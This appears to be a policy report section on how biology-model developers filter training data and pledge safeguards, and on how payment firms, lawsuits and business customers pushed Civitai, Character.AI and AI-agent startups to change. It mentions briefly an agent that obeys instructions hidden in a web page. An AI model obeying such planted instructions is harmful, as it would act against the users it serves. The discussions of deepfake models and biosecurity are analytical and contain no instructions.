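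Nobody seems to have checked whether signatories behaved differently after signing. Even if a different signatory had led each of the 17 biological models with a safeguard, that would be fewer than one in ten of the 186 signatories. The others may still have kept their word, because many may have released nothing risky, and a paper on a new model wouldn't normally mention where the laboratory buys its DNA. Epoch's two datasets could support a better test, in which somebody with access to the safeguard data compares signatories with scientists who build similar models but did not sign, before and after March 2024.

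### Why Evo and ESM3 left out viruses

Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, led the development of Evo, a model trained on the DNA of microbes. They left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, along with related viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi. Brian Hie of Stanford, one of the lead scientists, explained to Zimmer (2026) in *The New York Times*, "We just wanted to be extra careful." Evo 2, a much larger successor released in 2025, adds plant and animal DNA but still leaves out viruses that infect humans.

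The company EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins and other potentially concerning sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. According to Rivera, the company also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

Hie, Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute and Alexander Rives, who led the work on ESM3, all signed the 2024 pledge. But the pledge can't explain why the first Evo's developers filtered their data, because they posted their paper in February 2024, shortly before the pledge appeared in March. The open version of ESM3 followed in June, but its developers may already have chosen the data by March. Evo 2 continued the filtering that began with Evo. It seems more likely that these scientists were already worried about misuse, and so both filtered their data and signed the pledge.

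There is also no public record of an outsider asking either team to filter its training data. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists excluding virus and toxin data as an option for developers in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), but that report came out after both models. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) notes that the Evo team had itself called for a discussion among scientists, security experts and policymakers. The October 2023 summit may have influenced both teams, since scientists in the field were discussing these risks well before anyone signed a commitment.

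Filtering also sacrificed little that the developers cared about. Rivera reports that neither model's general performance suffered significantly, although the open ESM3 became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses. Despite the gap in Evo 2's knowledge, people have downloaded it more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, according to *Evo 2*, Arc Institute's review of the model's first year. Once a model's parameters are public, people can partly undo the filtering, as they can with the filtered language models from EleutherAI and its partners.

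These decisions can affect other developers too. About one in five models in Epoch's database adapts an existing model, and 58 of them build on a single family, ESM-2. People have also downloaded Evo 2's training data, which leaves out the same viruses, more than 48,000 times. Persuading the few groups behind such models and datasets could therefore achieve more than collecting another 100 signatures.

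### What funders, journals and governments require

By late 2026, almost no rules required university groups to add safeguards to biology models. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report models trained mainly on biological data using more than 10^23 operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Rivera doubts that the threshold was useful. AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, exceeded it at 1.38 × 10^23 operations, while RFdiffusion, which can design new proteins, used only 2.14 × 10^20, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold.

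The newer laws on frontier AI don't cover these models. Epoch estimates that the largest training runs in biology took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. A model that generates only DNA sequences would normally fall outside the European Commission's definition of a general-purpose model, which refers to language, images and video.

American research policy has changed more. Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026 the government banned federal support for defined kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful, and set up risk-based oversight of other life sciences research. These changes matter to universities because they depend on federal grants. But Chan and colleagues found no standard for deciding which model abilities should trigger precautions. One possible way to fill this gap is Rivera's 2025 proposal to extend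 the policy on dangerous research to a narrow class of computer-based pathogen studies and require a review before funding and again before release.

Buying DNA is closer to being regulated. Biden-era guidelines required federally funded buyers to use companies that screen, according to AI Directory, and the Trump administration ordered a revision of the screening framework in May 2025. The UK government has issued *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The Institute for Progress argues in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that two decades of voluntary measures have failed to get enough companies to screen, and that about 80% of them would have to do so to reduce the risk meaningfully. A scientist who keeps the pledge and orders only from companies that screen doesn't stop an attacker from ordering elsewhere.

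Scientists have also pressed journals to require more openness. In 2024 *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, which the reviewers had not seen either. Researchers protested in an open letter that nobody could properly test the claims and that others would waste time rebuilding the model. Google DeepMind then said it would release the model within six months. A university group that withheld a model for safety reasons could expect similar complaints and would have less standing to resist them.

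### Lost research and suspicion of motives

Many protein scientists distrust safety as a reason for secrecy. Google DeepMind withheld the parameters of its AlphaMissense model to prevent unsafe use, and some scientists suspected a commercial motive. The company's quick reversal on AlphaFold 3 made them more suspicious. When Curtis and colleagues surveyed protein researchers, most did not find the safety justifications for restricting tools credible. Yet roughly half had come across at least one published article whose safety or security implications worried them.

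Their strongest objection is that the hazardous data is also useful. Researchers need to know how viruses mutate to design vaccines and treatments, and gene therapy often uses modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Rivera adds that well-funded laboratories could get around restrictions by collecting their own data, while others would have to do without it.

The loss may be smaller than this suggests, for now. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biology models still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly, and that specialised tools beat them on specific tasks. A vaccine researcher may therefore lose little because Evo 2 was trained without data on human viruses. The same finding weakens the case for filtering, because a model that predicts these effects poorly is also less useful to an attacker. As the models improve, both the loss to researchers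 and the case for filtering will grow.

Restricting access would preserve more of the research value, since approved scientists could use the full model. But Rivera considers this too expensive for most academic groups, which would have to pay for servers, maintain the software and decide which applicants to trust. Biologists aren't specifically trained to judge whether an applicant is dangerous. Rivera proposes that US national laboratories host high-risk models for universities, and NTI also wants a shared platform. RAND is developing a cheaper form of help, a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from its developer's answers and suggest voluntary safeguards.

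Some scientists would rather control the training data. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers endorsed a plan to govern certain infectious-disease data much as hospitals handle sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). All of Us, a US health research programme, already has a similar system, in which users take training, agree to a code of conduct and need their institution to accept responsibility for them, but only have to apply once. If virus databases adopted such a system for their most hazardous new data, a vaccine group could still train on it, and developers with no interest in viruses would leave it out by not applying.

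## Startups under pressure from customers, payment firms and courts: Civitai and Character.AI

Unlike a university laboratory that releases a biology model, a startup usually has customers to lose, so people who can't persuade its founders may still be able to threaten its income. In 2025 payment firms put this kind of pressure on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, and families sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters. Both companies then banned something they had long allowed.

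### What startups do with their principles

Most AI startups that answer surveys have ethical principles, but far fewer have given anything up to follow them. In early 2021, *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed founders and executives at 225 AI startups, almost half of which had fewer than 11 employees. About 6% of the companies contacted replied. Of the 160 startups in the main analysis, 93 (58%) had a set of AI principles.

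Bessen and colleagues asked those 93 startups whether they had ever given anything up because of the principles. Thirty-seven had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some of their training data, and ten had dismissed an employee. More than half, or at least 47 startups, had done at least one of these things, which is 29% of the 160. These are changes in practice, but executives were reporting on their own companies, and those with good conduct to report may have been more willing to reply. Bessen and colleagues also acknowledge that the startups might have made some of these decisions without the principles.

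Startups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. The large companies may have insisted on higher standards or preferred partners that already had them.

Startups with experience of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, were 24 percentage points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped data. The second link may be partly an artefact, because a startup counted as having GDPR experience if it had moved staff or money to compliance or had deleted data to comply. An executive could therefore have reported the same deletion twice.

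The evidence on investors is contradictory. Bessen and colleagues' summary says that startups with institutional investors were more likely to have principles, but their main analysis found them about 25 percentage points less likely. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) later covered a larger sample of 376 startups, 59% of which had principles. Startups with principles did not raise more funding afterwards than those without, but startups that took costly steps, such as dropping data or refusing a customer, did raise more. Investors may reward such steps, or the most promising startups may be the ones that can afford them.

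These surveys provide little information about companies founded since ChatGPT's release. A more recent one, *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), covered 414 practitioners in 43 countries and was not limited to startups. It found that their familiarity with ethical principles and ways of reducing risk varied a lot by role and region.

The Finnish healthcare projects mentioned earlier suggest why small teams put ethics off. *This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight people on three projects that had little time or money. Several thought their ethical concerns had nothing to do with their current work, and one said, "It is just a prototype."

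But real customers were already testing the prototypes. One tool could affect the diagnosis of memory illness, and its developers thought it was enough to tell users that it only advised doctors. None of the teams had discussed how their system might affect the people it was for. Vakkuri and colleagues had chosen healthcare because they expected developers there to be more careful than most.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it could plausibly last. A team has no reason to deal with hypothetical harms while it is still trying to make its product work. Once the product works, it has users who like it as it is, which gives the team a reason not to change it.

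### Civitai before 2025

Civitai, founded in 2022, hosts image models made by its users. Most are adapters, small files that let a larger model reproduce a style, an object or a particular person's appearance. Someone who downloads an adapter of a real person can make any number of pictures of them, including sexual ones, on a home computer. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 the site had about three million registered users and investment from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

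*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 models on Civitai labelled as imitating a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads between them. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 imitated identifiable women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) estimated that about 15% of the site's adapters imitated real people. That is roughly 33,000 adapters, close to the count in *Deepfakes on Demand*.

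The technology news site 404 Media had been criticising Civitai since at least 2023. That November, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described a new feature that let users offer a reward for an AI model they wanted. Many of the requests were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

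Civitai responded to some of the criticism on the day 404 Media published another investigation, by blocking prompts in its own image generator that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. But that did nothing about models people had already downloaded. A broader filter on sexual images seemed unlikely to last. A supplier has little influence over a startup that can replace it within days, and Civitai soon told users that it had found a potential new computing supplier and that such images could be back "as soon as tomorrow".

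Civitai already banned explicit deepfakes but enforced the ban poorly. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found 323 requests for deepfakes. Of these, 24 included at least one sample image that Civitai itself had rated as mature. Meanwhile, the site was becoming more sexual. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of its images rated unsuitable for general audiences rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

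### What the payment firms wanted

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the ban followed pressure from payment processors. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from them on the site.

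Civitai lost its card processor despite these changes. In May the company announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. From then on, users would not be able to start new memberships or buy Buzz, the currency they spend on generating images.

On 22 May, the day before the cut-off, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes the removal as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and adds that it had to be complete that week. The company also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier and which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

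The influence of the laws is hard to separate from that of the payment firms, because payment firms also worry about illegal content. But the terms of the ban suggest that the payment firms were the immediate cause. Neither law required Civitai to carry out the ban within a week. The ban also went far beyond intimate images and covered innocent pictures of celebrities. Civitai's own example was fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. A company worried only about the Take It Down Act could have removed the sexual material and kept the innocent pictures.

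The press may have played a part too. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* credits the ban to both the payment firms and the outlet's own reporting. Years of articles had led Civitai to take only partial measures, but they may have helped alert the payment firms, whose demands Civitai couldn't ignore. Nobody outside those firms can say how much the articles mattered.

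### Where the models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which used data from Wagner and Cetinic. This changed practice on a large scale without persuading the thousands of uploaders affected. But Civitai could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, just as LAION could not recall its dataset.

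The month between the two sets of rules also gave people time to prepare. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found that on 24 April, the day after the first change, large numbers of Civitai models appeared on CivArchive, a site with no published content rules. In May, users organised an archive through the chat service Discord and shared a program for copying models to Hugging Face in batches.

404 Media found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website linked each deleted model to its new address, so people could search there for a model of a particular woman. Hugging Face's rules did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and the company did not answer 404 Media's questions about them.

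Another study, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), examined models that members of a 4chan community shared for making sexual images of people. The three sources' figures for how much banned material survived measure different things.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | About 10% (over 5,000 of at least 50,000) | Real-person models deleted by Civitai that a reporter found on Hugging Face |
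| Wang and colleagues | 12% | Harmful models of all kinds on eight sites that people could still get after the original host had banned them |
| *From Celebrities to Anyone* | 63% | Models the 4chan community shared through one archive that the original host had deleted at least once |

Only the first figure estimates what share of the banned models survived, and it is a minimum because the reporter checked one host. The other two studies sampled models that were still available and counted how many had been banned somewhere, so neither sample could include a model that had disappeared completely. The 63% is especially high because that archive exists partly to preserve models that other sites have removed.

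Wang and colleagues also defined harm broadly, to include anything that at least one of seven large hosts prohibits or restricts. Most of the 23,947 models in their sample were for sexual images, and more than a third infringed intellectual property. Only 935 imitated real people, but that figure can't be compared with the 34,000 celebrity models of early 2025. Wang and colleagues searched for particular keywords and counted only models that openly advertised a harmful use, so they would have missed a model called "Test model".

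Many creators moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. 404 Media (2025) reported that by July 2025 it too was restricting adult content and celebrity likenesses because of payment processors. Payment firms can therefore influence each commercial host that users move to, but they have less influence over an archive that charges nothing.

Some of the activity may have moved to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in mentions of models and similar resources there in July and August 2025, and suggests that Civitai's ban may have displaced people. But the data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level to compare with. The timing of the rise also fits Tensor.Art's new rules at least as well as it fits Civitai's ban.

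Losing income on Civitai didn't stop creators from selling elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found creators who used model pages to advertise paid versions and custom training on other sites. One operation had 668 models across three platforms and had completed 914 commissions.

The ban probably made these models harder to get for people who didn't already know where to look. This matters because a curious teenager could otherwise find a model of a classmate with one search. Nobody has measured whether the ban led to fewer sexual images of real people. Comparing the number of victims' complaints before and after May 2025 would test this better than counting models again.

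### Character.AI and the families' lawsuits

Character.AI lets users create and talk to chatbots that play characters. Many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. More families sued over the following year.

Character.AI introduced a separate version of the chat for teenagers in 2024. On 29 October 2025, it immediately limited users under 18 to two hours a day of open-ended chat and announced that it would end such chats for them by 25 November. The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reports that the two-hour limit would shrink in the meantime. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says the ban took effect on 25 November and that teenagers can still use other features.

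News reports at the time linked the ban to lawsuits and politics. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) mentions several suits accusing the company of endangering children, and *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) also mentions growing pressure from lawmakers. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered the company and six others to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots.

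Legislation explains less of the decision. California had passed an act on companion chatbots that October, but it did not take effect until January 2026, after Character.AI had acted. The act required operators to remind minors that they were talking to a machine and to suggest breaks, among other things. Character.AI went further by barring minors, which the act did not require.

Fear of stricter laws and of a large jury award may both have contributed. Lawsuits also hurt a startup long before a verdict, because it has to pay lawyers and hand over internal documents, and its investors read about the case in the news. No court had found Character.AI liable when it announced the ban. The threat from the lawsuits was enough, either alone or combined with other threats.

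The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. According to The Verge, Character.AI built its own system to estimate a user's age from information that includes the characters they choose to talk to. Any such system will miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its system identifies 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It would block 90,000 minors, miss 10,000, and wrongly flag 45,000 adults. A stricter system would catch more minors but annoy more paying adults, so the company has a reason not to make it too strict.

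Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about age checks and wider harms from chatbots. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that teenagers who lost an AI companion too suddenly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. The company had given them four weeks. A slower withdrawal would have eased that risk, but it would also have left teenagers exposed for longer to the risk that prompted the ban.

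The ban's effect on teenagers also depends on where they went next. Character.AI's user numbers don't show whether they stopped talking to chatbots or switched to a rival with weaker rules. The company found other things to sell, and by July 2026 it was offering interactive microdramas, short soap operas that viewers can talk to, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Character.AI’s Latest Bet Is Microdramas That Talk Back*.

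### What business customers ask for

Startups that sell to other companies face a less visible form of pressure from customers. Before signing a contract, a large buyer often sends a security questionnaire asking where the seller stores data, who can see it and whether an independent auditor has checked this. Sellers commonly answer with a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls, or with certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A newer standard, ISO 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems.

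A startup that fails a buyer's questionnaire loses the sale, so buyers can get what they ask for. The best evidence on whether they ask about the right things comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. It was based on public information, which the developers had four weeks to correct.

| What the public record contained | Agents out of 30 |
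|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2, ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 | 25 |
| A programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just the model it uses | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The only four agents with their own safety report, and the only three with third-party testing, came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most companies outside the frontier labs build on a model from one of these three, and Staufer complains in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath". Testing the model won't reveal what happens once a startup has connected it to a customer's email and let it send messages.

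Developers disclosed the least about the safety of products made for businesses, which suggests that business customers were not demanding evidence of it. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety-related entries on business agents, compared with 44% for chat applications. HubSpot's agents, for example, had several compliance certifications, and a security firm had run a penetration test on them, but HubSpot had published neither the test's method nor its results.

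Some buyers may know more than the public because sellers often share audit reports privately. The Index also covers prominent products, many from companies worth over $1 billion, so it is weak evidence about a startup with ten employees. Such a startup probably publishes less, though it might show a demanding customer more of its work.

The Index also does not show how many agents had ISO 42001 certification, since the 25 could be certified to any of several standards. Even a count of certificates would mostly measure procedures. A company can have a documented process for managing AI risks and still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

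Insurers have a stronger reason than most buyers to care about how an AI agent behaves, because they pay when it does damage. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a company that also insures them, is an attempt to use this incentive. It gives startups a financial reason to make their products safer only if safer products get cheaper cover. In another invented example, a startup that could cut its annual premium from $20,000 to $12,000 by passing a set of tests would have a reason to spend up to $8,000 a year on passing them. If the insurer charged everyone the same, or excluded the worst harms from the policy, the startup would gain little by testing.

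### Whether the pressure matches the risk

People with money at stake act on the risks that affect them, which may not be the most serious ones. For example, Civitai's first set of rules in 2025, adopted under pressure from payment firms, banned fetish content about invented characters but only demonetised AI models of real women, who could actually be harmed.

Other platforms have had similar experiences with payment firms. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, a site for adult creators, banned most content featuring humanlike animals and blamed payment processors, which had classified some of it as simulated bestiality. The payment firm Stripe cut off WishTender, a gift-list site that is popular with sex workers but allows no nudity. Yet 404 Media had earlier reported that Stripe was processing payments for Civitai.

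Courts examine harm more carefully, but only after somebody has suffered it. Garcia could sue because her son had died. Nobody can sue over a biology model that might help someone make a dangerous virus in five years, and after a pandemic a small startup could never pay the damages. Payment firms and customers have no leverage over a volunteer who gives a model away. Commercial pressure is therefore weakest for the gravest risks from open-weight models.

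Other forms of pressure on Civitai had already failed. The women whose faces people were using had no influence over the company, and neither did the researchers and journalists who spoke up for them. The payment firms had no special insight into consent, but they could cut off the site's income, and within about a month they got it to remove material it had defended for years. Someone who wants a startup to take a precaution could reasonably begin by finding out who it depends on to stay in business.

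That argument justifies using the pressure, but not letting payment firms decide its purpose. Legislators could define the harm so that the firms have less to guess, and the firms could publish their rules and let companies appeal. Civitai said it was working with others in the industry on ways to verify consent. This might eventually let it bring back models of people who had agreed to them. Verifying consent would address the harm much more precisely than a ban on Indiana Jones, but Civitai had only a week to satisfy its prospective payment partners.
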